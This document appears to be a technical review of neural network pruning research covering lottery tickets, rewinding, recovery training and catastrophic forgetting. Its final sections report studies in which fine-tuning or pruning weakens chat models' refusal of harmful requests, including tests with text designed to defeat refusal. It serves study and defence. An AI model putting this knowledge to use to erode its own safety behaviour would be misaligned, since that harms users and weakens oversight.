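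Frankle and Carbin pruned a small network for recognising handwritten digits to 21% of its weights and reset those weights to their original starting values. When retrained, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. When they kept the same weights but gave them new random starting values, training took 2.5 times as long as with the original values, and accuracy was half a point lower. They call a reset network a "winning ticket" if it has far fewer weights than the full network and matches its test accuracy in no more training steps.

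A winning ticket therefore learns the task again from the same data, because the reset discards the values its weights reached in the first round of training. It inherits only its starting values and the mask, which depends on that first round. The definition also refers only to test accuracy. A ticket could meet it while getting different images right than the original network did, or while performing much worse on blurred ones, so the result is no evidence that pruning preserves a network's other behaviour.

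### Rewinding and linear mode connectivity

The procedure failed on larger networks. The full ResNet-50 scored about 76.1% on ImageNet photographs. The sparse version scored 73.7% with its weights reset to their initial values, hardly better than the 73.4% it reached from new random weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues fixed this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) by rewinding, which sets the surviving weights back to their values at an early training step instead of step 0. Rewinding to the fifth of 90 epochs (passes through the training data) let the sparse ResNet-50 match the full network.

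To explain why those few epochs matter, they tested whether a network had already settled on one solution. They trained it to step k, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. Then they blended the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions α and measured the

error barrier = highest error of αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ − average error of W₁ and W₂.

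If each copy has an error of 24% and the worst blend has 25%, the barrier is 1 point. Two networks counted as linearly connected if the barrier was under 2 points. When the copies split at step 0, their blends did no better than guessing for every network except the smallest. Copies of the full ResNet-50 were connected if they split after epoch 18, and pruned copies if they split after epoch 5. At the highest sparsities studied, pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when their copies were connected.

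Early training therefore gives a large network something that the mask and the random starting values cannot. The pruned network does inherit learned weights, but for ResNet-50 they come from only the first 5.5% of training. The barrier also measures only error rate, and the test compared retrained copies with each other rather than with the parent.

In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020), Renda, Frankle and Carbin turned rewinding into a practical method of recovery training. They compared three ways to retrain a pruned network for t epochs after an original training run of T epochs. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

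| Method | Surviving weights start from | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Their final values | The small final rate throughout |
| Weight rewinding | Their values at epoch T − t | Repeats the last t epochs of the original schedule |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Their final values | Repeats the last t epochs of the original schedule |

The learning rates can differ by a factor of 100. In the original ResNet-50 schedule, the final rate is 0.0004, but a network rewound by 60 of its 90 epochs restarts at 0.04.

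Weight rewinding gave more accurate networks than fine-tuning, even though it discards the later part of what the parent learned. Learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the parent's final weights but retrains with the earlier, larger steps, did as well or slightly better, and a ResNet-50 with about a sixth of its weights matched its parent. Keeping the final weights therefore helped test accuracy a little, but being free to move away from them helped more. Renda and colleagues measured accuracy on data of the same kind as the training data. Larger steps may also move the network further from its parent's behaviour on other inputs, which such a test would not detect.

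### Pruned vision networks against networks trained from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, challenged the idea that inherited weights matter at all. They took structured pruning methods for vision networks and trained each resulting small network again from random weights. One run lasted as many epochs as the parent's training, and another used about as much computation, which allows more epochs because the network is smaller. These are their results on ImageNet for a method that removes filters (the channels of a vision network) with small weights, at two levels of pruning:

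| ResNet-34 | Parent | Pruned and fine-tuned | Scratch, same epochs | Scratch, same computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 73.31% | 72.56% | 72.77% | 73.03% |
| Version B | 73.31% | 72.29% | 72.55% | 72.91% |

The networks trained from scratch did slightly better. Liu and colleagues conclude that structured pruning is useful mainly for finding a good shape for the small network, such as the number of channels in each layer. They also report that winning tickets lose their advantage over new random weights when the learning rate is well chosen.

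Their own results include exceptions. With ThiNet, another method of removing channels, all three small versions of VGG-16 did worse when trained from scratch for the same number of epochs than after pruning, and needed the longer training to catch up. With unstructured pruning on ImageNet, networks trained from scratch did not catch up. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) therefore limits the claim to filter pruning in which the engineer decides beforehand what share of each layer to remove.

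The learning rate may account for much of the remaining result. Liu and colleagues followed the common practice of fine-tuning at the lowest rate from the parent's training. In *Dynamical Isometry*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021) cite work in which raising the initial rate from 0.001 to 0.01 improved a pruned ResNet-34 by more than one point, which is larger than either gap in the table. They argue that small changes in the input should keep about the same size as they pass through the network, but that pruning makes them shrink and a higher learning rate repairs this sooner. They report that with a better rate, even simple filter pruning beats training from scratch.

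They studied the effect most closely in a seven-layer toy network for handwritten digits. After they removed 80% of its neurons, retraining at the lower learning rate brought it to 90.5% accuracy in 90 epochs and 92.5% in 900, compared with 92.8% for the parent. When they adjusted the remaining weights before retraining to restore the flow of signals, it matched the parent after 90 epochs. So a pruned network can score badly because its parts no longer work together, even when it can regain nearly all its accuracy.

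### The same comparison with language models

*Small LLMs*, by Xu and colleagues, repeats the comparison in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* on a much larger scale. Zhuang Liu and Mingjie Sun worked on both papers. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight parent on 200 billion tokens and removed half of it with each of six methods. They retrained every pruned model on 50 billion new tokens by ordinary next-token prediction, without distillation. For each pruned model they also trained two copies from random weights, one on the same 50 billion tokens and one on all 250 billion used to train the parent and the pruned model. When a method zeroed individual weights, the copies kept its mask and the remaining weights were given new random values, much as in Frankle and Carbin's control.

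The table gives average accuracy, in percent, across eight benchmarks. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA are two more structured pruning methods, which here removed mainly channels. The parent model scored 68.6%.

| Method | What it removes | Scratch, 50 billion | Pruned, retrained on 50 billion | Scratch, 250 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minitron depth | Layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron width | Channels | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
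| FLAP | Channels | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Channels | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda 2:4 | Two weights in every four | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| SparseGPT 2:4 | Two weights in every four | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT | Single weights | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

After training on the same 50 billion tokens, every pruned model scored 3.7 to 8.8 points higher than a copy that started from random weights, so inherited weights help at that amount of training.

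The comparison with 250 billion tokens is much closer. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning single weights keeps an advantage that extra data can't replace, while a longer run from scratch can match coarser pruning. The two methods that remove single weights without a fixed pattern do beat the longer run, by 0.9 and 1.2 points, and removing layers falls 1.8 points behind it. But FLAP, which removes whole channels, has the largest lead, at 1.4 points. Most of that accuracy lead comes from a single test, BoolQ, though FLAP's perplexity on Wikipedia text is also clearly better than the longer run's (7.97 against 8.82).

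These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty, so leads of about one point are suggestive at best. The published standard errors for the eight tests imply an error of about 0.4 points in each average and up to 0.6 in the difference between two models. Any variation between training runs would add to this, but the team did not measure it.

The result for Minitron width looks especially doubtful. The same pruned model, retrained on only 30 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 8.03 on Wikipedia text, compared with 9.01 after 50 billion and 8.69 for the model trained from scratch on 250 billion. Its average accuracy was also higher than that of either. More training on the same kind of text should not make a model this much worse, so the 50-billion run may have gone badly. If so, inherited channels help more than the main table suggests.

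Using the same number of tokens doesn't mean using the same amount of computation either. If computation is proportional to weights times tokens, training a 4.5-billion-weight model from scratch on 250 billion tokens takes about 60% as much computation as training the 8-billion-weight parent, pruning it and retraining the result. But an engineer who downloads a finished parent only has to prune and retrain it, which takes far less computation than training the smaller model from scratch.

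### How long the head start lasts

The team also varied the amount of training. These are the average accuracies after removing half the layers:

| Training tokens for the small model | From scratch | From pruned weights | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | 49.8 | 60.7 | 10.9 |
| 30 billion | 55.5 | 62.6 | 7.1 |
| 50 billion | 60.7 | 64.4 | 3.7 |
| 250 billion | 66.0 | 67.0 | 1.0 |
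| 500 billion | 67.3 | 68.1 | 0.8 |

Most of the inheritance is therefore a head start that more data can replace. The quality of the parent also matters. When Xu and colleagues pruned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had seen about 15 trillion tokens, the lead after 500 billion retraining tokens was 1.9 points instead of 0.8. The parent they trained themselves was rather weak, with a perplexity of 15.8 on C4, a collection of web text. That was worse than the 14.8 of the half-size model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens. Experiments with such a parent may underestimate how much a model inherits from a strong one.

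Few recovery runs are long enough for this replacement to happen. LLM-Pruner used about 50,000 examples, and the small models in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* trained on at most 4.48 million tokens. A language model with random weights would learn almost nothing useful from so little text. So if a pruned model regains most of its ability to call functions after a million tokens, the surviving weights must already have contained most of what that ability requires. The origin of recovered abilities is much less clear after Nvidia's 94 billion tokens of distillation, because the model could have learned a lot from the text and from its teacher.

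Removing more layers also reduces the head start from pruned weights. After 50 billion retraining tokens, that head start was 3.7 points with 16 of the 32 layers left, 1.2 with eight, 0.7 with four and nothing measurable with two. Xu and colleagues present this as a general effect of heavier pruning, but their results for narrowing layers don't fit that pattern. When layers were narrowed, the head start was 6.4 points with half the weights removed, 8.0 with 62.5% removed and still 5.1 with 81% removed. A narrow network that keeps all 32 layers seems to inherit more than a wide one with two, even when both have about 1.5 billion weights.

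### Recovery from near-random output

A score taken straight after pruning is a poor guide to how much a model has inherited. Pruning with Minitron width raised the parent's perplexity on C4 from 15.8 to 24,686 and lowered its accuracy to 33.5%, about chance level. After 50 billion tokens of retraining, the pruned model had a perplexity of 14.6 and an accuracy of 66.3%, while the copy that started from random weights had 17.5 and 59.9%.

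Judged by its answers, the pruned model had lost its abilities, but its weights were still a much better starting point for training than random ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that removing channels had badly distorted the scale of the signals between layers. That would resemble the damage in the digit network, where the parts had stopped working together. Removing layers instead gave a much better perplexity of 504 before recovery training, but accuracy after it was lower, at 64.4%.

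*Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) found a similar mismatch in small vision networks. Choosing which weights to remove by estimating how much each removal would raise the loss preserved the loss better than removing the smallest weights, but did not reliably produce better networks after fine-tuning.

It is harder to say what the damaged language model inherited. Its weights may have contained facts and grammar, or only useful general properties that any trained language model would have, such as suitable sizes and directions. The comparison in *Small LLMs* can't separate these possibilities because all its copies start from the same standard kind of random initialisation. One test could shuffle the surviving weights within each layer, which would preserve their sizes but destroy what they encode. Another could use a parent trained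 on another language, which would show how much of the benefit is specific to English.

Among sparse models, the pruned model may also score higher partly because the model it is compared with, which has a fixed mask and new random values, is unusually hard to train, as Frankle and Carbin found. At 50% sparsity this effect seems small, since the sparse copies trained on 250 billion tokens scored between 66.2% and 67.2%, about the same as the ordinary networks.

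The tests also limit what the comparison can establish. They consist of perplexity on four text collections and eight benchmarks, such as BoolQ and WinoGrande, in which the model chooses a short answer. None requires the model to write out a solution or a program, the kind of task that pruned models recover least well. The scores also don't show whether a recovered model resembles its parent more than an equally good model trained from scratch does. Liebenwein and colleagues found direct behavioural evidence of inheritance in small vision networks, where pruned networks agreed with their parents more than separately trained networks did.

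### Do the old mechanisms return?

A model could inherit useful weights and still build new mechanisms from them. Some evidence on whether this happens comes from research on ordinary fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning changes a model's abilities or only how the model uses them. They trained small language models to count how often a chosen letter, such as a or b, occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count only b.

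In some versions of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred once more than a. A model that had rarely practised counting b could get full marks by counting a and adding one, but it then failed on strings without this pattern. It also seemed to have lost the ability to report the number of a's. But removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored that ability, and a simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the model's intermediate layers. The researchers call what fine-tuning added a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an ability that remains in place.

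They also trained models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they gave the same final training to a model that had never seen stories with twists. One fine-tuned model and the control both began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model was at 56% and the control at 31%, and after 300 steps they were at 69% and 44%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably represents only 16 stories. However, the fine-tuned models' training loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to levels that the controls never reached.

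These models still had all their weights, so the hidden ability was intact, whereas pruning can remove part of the mechanism itself. Still, the experiments suggest how a short round of recovery training might work. If enough of a mechanism survives, a small correction could bring it back into use, even on inputs missing from the recovery data. But the training could also add a shortcut like "count a and add one", which would raise the score on familiar tests without restoring the general ability. Jain and colleagues found such small changes mainly at low learning rates, so the higher rates that work well after pruning may rewrite more of the model.

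In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its marks that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After retraining on the same task, the score recovered to 0.915 in two epochs and 0.928 in eight.

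Retraining restored the score without restoring the model's original internal arrangement. Before pruning, neurons that responded strongly to place names were most common in the last layer, where they made up 22% of neurons. After retraining, they made up only 9% of that layer's surviving neurons, and the highest share, 20%, was two layers earlier. The neurons that began responding to place names tended to have responded to related words before. For example, one that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now responded most strongly to "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Nordic", and still to "Bronze".

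This suggests that the model builds a new mechanism from old parts with related functions, which falls between inheriting an ability and learning it afresh. Lo and colleagues warn that a neuron's new role only tends to be related to its old one. The speed of recovery is also weak evidence that knowledge of place names had survived, because the original model had needed only three epochs to learn the task. The model may have relearned the task in the same way, from general knowledge of English and labelled examples.

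Another result complicates the claim that the researchers removed the neurons that mattered most. In DistilGPT2, zeroing the half of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while zeroing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The chosen neurons were therefore less necessary for the task than neurons picked at random. Both versions later scored higher than they had before the zeroing.

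It is also unclear why an attention head for completing years in DistilGPT-2 closely resembles one in GPT-2. The resemblance could come from the weights copied from GPT-2, from training on GPT-2's outputs, or from the task itself, if most networks solve it that way. Training a network of the same size as DistilGPT-2 from random weights and without a teacher would help separate these explanations. If that network's head resembled GPT-2's just as closely, the resemblance would not be evidence of inheritance.

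## Can recovery training erase what compression spared?

Recovery training changes the weights that survived compression, so it can damage abilities that compression left intact. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training a network on one thing makes it lose something else it had learned. The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen described this in small networks in 1989.

It happens because abilities share weights. Take again the network with a single output unit. Suppose its output for input b is right and its output for input a is wrong by an amount e. A training step on a changes the weights by −εea, where ε is the step size, so the output for b moves by

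−εe(a·b).

The output for b was already right, so any change makes it wrong. If compression had randomly disturbed that output too, the same kind of training step would have helped on average. In this simple network, retraining on a tends to improve outputs that compression damaged and worsen those it left intact, unless the recovery data also includes b.

In a larger network, the new training may overwrite the weights that computed an answer, so the model has to relearn it. Or the training may strengthen a competing response, which suppresses the old answer without removing the computation behind it.

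In an early example, *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Instance Retrieval* (2017) pruned networks that find matching photographs and then fine-tuned them on pictures of landmarks. The networks became much better at matching buildings but worse at matching everyday objects, with every pruning rule used.

### Self-data distillation

In *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*, Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) showed that recovery training can make a pruned language model worse. They removed between 2 and 10 consecutive layers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained LoRA weights on 50,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by another model, Mixtral 8x7B.

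In a second version, the parent model rewrote each solution. The team kept the rewrite if its final answer matched the original's, and otherwise used the original solution. They call this self-data distillation, although the pruned model is trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the text, without using the parent's probabilities. The table gives average scores over GSM8K and five multiple-choice tests. The parent averaged 69.4.

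| Layers removed | No recovery training | Trained on the original solutions | Trained on the parent's versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 66.2 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| 4 | 64.1 | 58.7 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 51.8 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| 8 | 48.9 | 53.0 | 59.9 |
| 10 | 46.4 | 47.6 | 55.9 |

With two or four layers removed, training on the original solutions lowered the average score by more than five points. With six removed, it raised the average by almost five points, but the whole gain came from GSM8K, which rose from 1.3% to 43.8%. The average of the other five tests fell from 61.9% to 59.2%. The loss was clearest on MMLU, where pruning six layers had lowered the score only from 68.2% to 67.4%, and recovery training then lowered it to 60.0%. Training on the parent's versions of the solutions lowered it only to 65.0%.

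Training on mathematics could even make a model worse at mathematics. After training on the original solutions, the model without four layers fell from 56.2% to 44.4% on GSM8K, while the model without six layers rose from near zero to 43.8%. Because the two final scores are so close, they probably reflect the training solutions more than the pruning. The original solutions, written by Mixtral, mix prose with Python code, which may not suit the test. After training on the parent's versions of the solutions, the same two models scored 69.4% and 66.6%.

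Thangarasa and colleagues also used a program that measures similarity of meaning to compare the models' GSM8K answers with the parent's. Training on the parent's versions of the solutions kept the answers closer to the parent's. The benefit was smaller in Mistral 7B, where training on the parent's versions beat training on the original solutions by 1.4 to 2.3 points with four or more layers removed, compared with 6.1 to 8.3 points in Llama.

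In later work, *COMPACT* and Shrestha and colleagues also recovered more by training on text from the parent, but in *ShortOPD*, training on the parent's answers gave lower multiple-choice scores than training on reference answers. Other studies trained on the parent's probabilities rather than just its text, which also avoided most of the harm that training on labels did to quantized reasoning models.

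### Separating the two losses

Recovery training can cause losses that are masked by larger gains, so comparing a model's scores before and after training doesn't always reveal them. For example, when GSM8K rises from 1.3% to 43.8%, we can't tell from those two numbers whether the training data is also holding the score down.

The obvious control is to give the uncompressed parent the same recovery training and test it too. If each name below stands for a score, then

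parent − recovered = (parent − retrained parent) + (retrained parent − recovered).

The first bracket gives the loss that training causes without any compression, and the second gives the further loss that comes with compression.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) ran this control on DeiT-III, an image classifier. Zhang pruned the network with Wanda and retrained every version, including the unpruned parent, for two passes over the ImageNet training set. The parent's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6% during this retraining.

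| Weights removed | Accuracy after training | Points below the original parent | Points below the retrained parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.6% | 2.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 81.6% | 2.1 | 0 |
| 70% | 80.4% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 76.9% | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 61.5% | 22.2 | 20.1 |

The retrained parent lost two points, just as much as the 50% model. Without this control, the 50% model's loss would seem to come from pruning. The parent's loss probably came from the training settings. Narrow data can't explain it, because ImageNet was the parent's original training set. When Zhang retrained the parent at a tenth of the learning rate, it kept 83.0%.

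The control also shows that retraining, rather than pruning, could account for most of the changes in individual answers. With 70% of its weights removed, the recovered network gave the same label as the original parent on 87.8% of images. The retrained parent matched the original on only 90.0%.

However, pruning clearly reduced robustness. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of each network's internal signals with their average values, the original parent kept 76% of its accuracy and the retrained parent kept 74%. The networks with 70% of their weights removed kept only about half of their accuracy.

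The split adds up exactly, but it doesn't prove that training caused the same harm in the pruned network as in the parent. A smaller network may have less room to learn new material without disturbing old abilities. Distillation doesn't need this kind of control, because a parent trained to match its own outputs already has a loss of zero and almost nothing to change. A compressed student can still forget if matching the parent more closely on the recovery data makes it less accurate on other inputs.

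Work on pruned language models seems to lack the full control, in which the unpruned model gets the same recovery training. Thangarasa and colleagues do not report results for an unpruned Llama fine-tuned on the same solutions, which would show whether about 45% on GSM8K was the most that training on them could achieve. The nearest equivalent is Nvidia's teacher correction, which lowered the unpruned Mistral NeMo's science score by 2.8 points, a loss that pruning can't have caused.

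### Forgetting without compression

Fine-tuning can severely damage a model even without compression. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, the instruction set that many pruning studies use as recovery data. When they updated all the weights, its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to guessing. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.3% to 50.6%. The training settings probably contributed to such large losses, but these results make it less surprising that *PASER* reported near-chance scores after training a pruned model on all of Alpaca.

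The damage can also fall almost entirely on one ability. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and tested each of the 14 resulting models on nine others. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points, 55 rose by at least three, and 41 changed by less than that. Thirteen of the 14 models had at least one of these drops, but an average would have hidden most of them. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on GSM8K.

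Training on harmless data can also weaken refusal. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the old task and the user's data as the new one. They observed it after training models on school mathematics, film review sentiment and programming. Guo and colleagues found that refusal of harmful requests dropped sharply in both Llama and Qwen, usually much more than scores on knowledge tests did.

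### Was refusal erased or suppressed?

In the same study, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusal even after the longest fine-tuning run, and 10 were enough after a shorter one. Making the model begin its reply with an apology also greatly reduced harmful answers without changing any weights.

Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests in place but disconnects it from refusal. To test this, they translated the model's intermediate states into words at each layer. Signals for refusal still grew through the later layers, but signals for compliance became stronger. This is good evidence that some of the original refusal mechanism survived.

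Another of their tests is less informative. Just before the fine-tuned model wrote its first word, they replaced its final layer's state with the original safe model's, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the model does almost nothing after the final layer except convert that state into word probabilities, so copying the state would restore the original preference no matter where in the network the damage had occurred.

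Quick restoration suggests that refusal was suppressed rather than erased, because 50 examples seem too few to teach a complicated behaviour from nothing. But a model that already understands harmful requests from its general training might need only a few examples to learn to refuse them, even if it had never done so before. The missing control is a similar model without safety training, given the same 50 examples. Jain and colleagues ran this kind of control with their stories about plot twists.

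The restored behaviour may also differ from the original. A model just trained on refusals could refuse too much, and the knowledge tests that Guo and colleagues used to check for side effects would not detect this. In one Llama model, restoration lowered the score on the yes-or-no test BoolQ by 10.6 points. Refusal can also return without a similar recovery in other abilities. In another Llama model where it returned, the MMLU score rose only from 30.6% to 32.7%, compared with 66.5% before fine-tuning.

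### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Two proposals from 2026 try to regain forgotten abilities without repeating the fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir assume that each fine-tuning update combines a few strong changes, which teach the new task, with many weak ones that are mostly noise. Their method, DG-Hard, works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the update.
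2. Split the update into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that gives its strength.
3. Discard every direction whose singular value is below a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median singular value.
4. Add what remains of the update to the original weights.

If the singular values were 9, 4, 2, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the median would be 1 and the method would keep only the first two directions. The threshold comes from a mathematical result on separating a simple pattern from random noise, so the method needs no data or training.

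The table compares it with three alternatives: blending the original and fine-tuned weights, fine-tuning with LoRA from the start, and pruning the fine-tuning update rather than the model, as in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025). "Side gains" are improvements on tests that the fine-tuning did not target.

| Method | Damage repaired or avoided | Side gains kept | Target-task score kept |
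| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Blending weights | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| LoRA | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% |
| Pruning the update | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

DG-Hard gives the best balance, mainly because it keeps more of the side gains, although simple blending did slightly better on the worst losses. In the medical model, DG-Hard repaired 87.6% of the largest loss, which implies a GSM8K score of about 82%. The repair starts from the original weights, so this result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still contained the ability.

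The method also moved refusal rates back towards their original values. Training on a commonsense task had lowered one Qwen model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 96.0% to 81.0%, and the repair raised it to 94.5%. Training on another task had raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered it to 4.0%. But in the medical model, fine-tuning had raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95.0% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered it to 91.5%, which is below the original rate.

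*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network, about 0.13% as large as the model. This network takes the model's intermediate states as input and corrects the final one before the model outputs a word. A gate sets the strength of the correction between 0 and 1 for each prompt. Training pushes the gate towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the specialised task.

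Training a new side network for every model would take a lot of compute, so a second network, the hypernetwork, learns to generate them. Its input is a "fingerprint" of the fine-tuned model, which is the average difference between that model's internal states and the original model's on 150 general prompts. Tang and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on models fine-tuned for nine specialised tasks and tested it on models fine-tuned for three others. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score on their specialised tasks.

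The first figure measures retention, so it doesn't show how much of the forgotten ability returned. The side networks also learn from labelled examples of general tasks, so part of the improvement could be new learning. The gate was trained to distinguish only two kinds of prompt, so its behaviour on a third kind, such as a harmful request, is uncertain.

The main experiments in both papers use uncompressed models, and neither method would be easy to apply to compressed ones. DG-Hard needs an undamaged starting model. If it started from the compressed model, discarding weak changes could also discard useful repairs, and Abro and Tahir acknowledge that their method can fail when the useful part of an update is spread over many directions. It would also make pruned weights nonzero, unless the engineer zeroed them again. After LoRA training it would do nothing, because a rank-8 update has only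 eight nonzero singular values, so the median of all its singular values is zero, and so is the threshold. HyperRepair looks easier to adapt, since the parent could supply the reference states, but a model with missing layers would need a new way to match its states to the parent's.

### Safeguards during recovery training

The most direct safeguard is to mix older data into the new. Alssum and colleagues compared six ways of protecting refusal in uncompressed models, and the best was a method called dark experience replay. It stores some safety prompts together with the logits that the safe model gave for them. During training on new data, it minimises

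error on new data + λ × average squared difference from the stored logits,

where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. An engineer could do the same in recovery training with the parent's logits, but only for behaviours that someone had thought to store. Replaying general pretraining data would cover more, but the data is rarely available and adds to the cost of training.

Mixing in other kinds of data can help a little too. Thangarasa and colleagues replaced part of their mathematics data with Alpaca instructions, again using the parent's answers, and the average score of the model without six layers rose from 63.3 to 63.8. Training one copy of the model on each dataset and blending the copies' weights raised it to 64.8. Variety may also matter more than the length of training. In *LLM-Pruner*, more than two passes over 50,000 examples made the model worse, but training on 2.59 million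 examples brought it within 0.89% of its parent.

Other safeguards limit how far the weights can move. Elastic weight consolidation, another of the six methods, adds the penalty

sum over all weights of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²,

where θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ,old is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ estimates how important it is to the old task. In a compressed model, though, the old values include the damage that recovery training is meant to repair. A low learning rate raises the same conflict. It reduced forgetting in Zhang's unpruned network, but Renda and colleagues found that pruned vision networks recovered better at high rates. Matching the parent's outputs avoids this conflict because it allows the weights to move as long as the parent's behaviour returns.

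LoRA limits the update by training only small added matrices. It greatly reduced forgetting in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where Llama kept an MMLU score of 65.3% after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, compared with 28.0% when all the weights could change. LoRA also slowed the loss of refusal, but this protection weakened with more data. In the pruned Llama, LoRA did not prevent MMLU from dropping from 67.4% to 60.0%, and changing who wrote the solutions made more difference than using LoRA.

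## What happens to refusal and other safety behaviour?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud. This training uses far less text than teaching the model language and facts, and researchers often call the resulting behaviour sparse. "Sparse" can mean that refusal depends on few of the model's weights, so pruning might accidentally remove it. It can also mean that refusal appears in few training examples, so losing it barely changes the usual measures and recovery training may do little to restore it.

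A behaviour can depend on a small part of a model even if examples of it are common. Programs are full of brackets, for example, yet Shrestha and colleagues badly damaged one model's ability to close them by removing a single layer.

### Rare behaviour and average scores

Suppose that refusals make up 0.05% of the tokens in a test text, and that pruning adds 2 nats to the cross-entropy on those tokens. This is a severe loss. The model now gives each of these tokens about a seventh of its former probability, so a word that had 90% falls to 12%. But the average cross-entropy rises by only

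0.0005 × 2 = 0.001 nats,

and a perplexity of 8.000 becomes 8.000 × e^0.001, or 8.008. That is a rise of 0.1%, compared with 3.5% for the pruned Mistral-7B in the experiments on social bias.

Distillation has the same weakness, because it usually minimises a KL divergence averaged over all tokens. The 4-bit model that Xin and colleagues distilled was only 0.004 nats from its parent on average, but a divergence of 2 nats on 0.2% of the tokens would alone produce that average. If refusals made up 0.05% of the recovery data, a million tokens would include only 500 from refusals, or about ten short replies.

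Pruning can also fail to preserve rare behaviour, because the sample texts that guide a method like Wanda affect which weights it keeps. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned half the weights of two Llama chat models, once using ordinary instructions as the sample texts and once using refusals of harmful requests. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model failed to refuse, first as plain requests and then with added text designed to defeat refusal.

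| | Unpruned | Pruned using ordinary instructions | Pruned using refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, plain | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 2 7B, with added text | 9 | 24 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, with added text | 1 | 13 | 4 |

At the same sparsity, the models pruned using refusals kept most of their resistance to the added text, so part of the damage came from leaving refusals out of the sample texts. But the sample refusals and the test requests came from the same collection, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harmful request.

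Pruning does not always lower a model's safety score. When von Rad and colleagues used Wanda to zero half the weights in two models, Qwen2.5-7B kept 77% of its original safety score but Llama 3.1 8B kept 101%, although Llama lost much more of its mathematical ability. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) claims that pruning treats safety-related weights as noise because safety is such a small part of a model's training, but this claim is too broad, and the paper offers no measurements of its own.

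### Does refusal depend on a few weights?

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 3% of the weights in Llama 2 chat models are critical to safety but matter little for anything else. Without those weights, the models lost most of their tendency to refuse, while their general ability fell only slightly.

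Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the critical weights during later fine-tuning protected refusal only against small changes to the model. They suspect that fine-tuning builds new routes around the old safety mechanism. Recovery training might therefore weaken refusal even if every critical weight survived compression.

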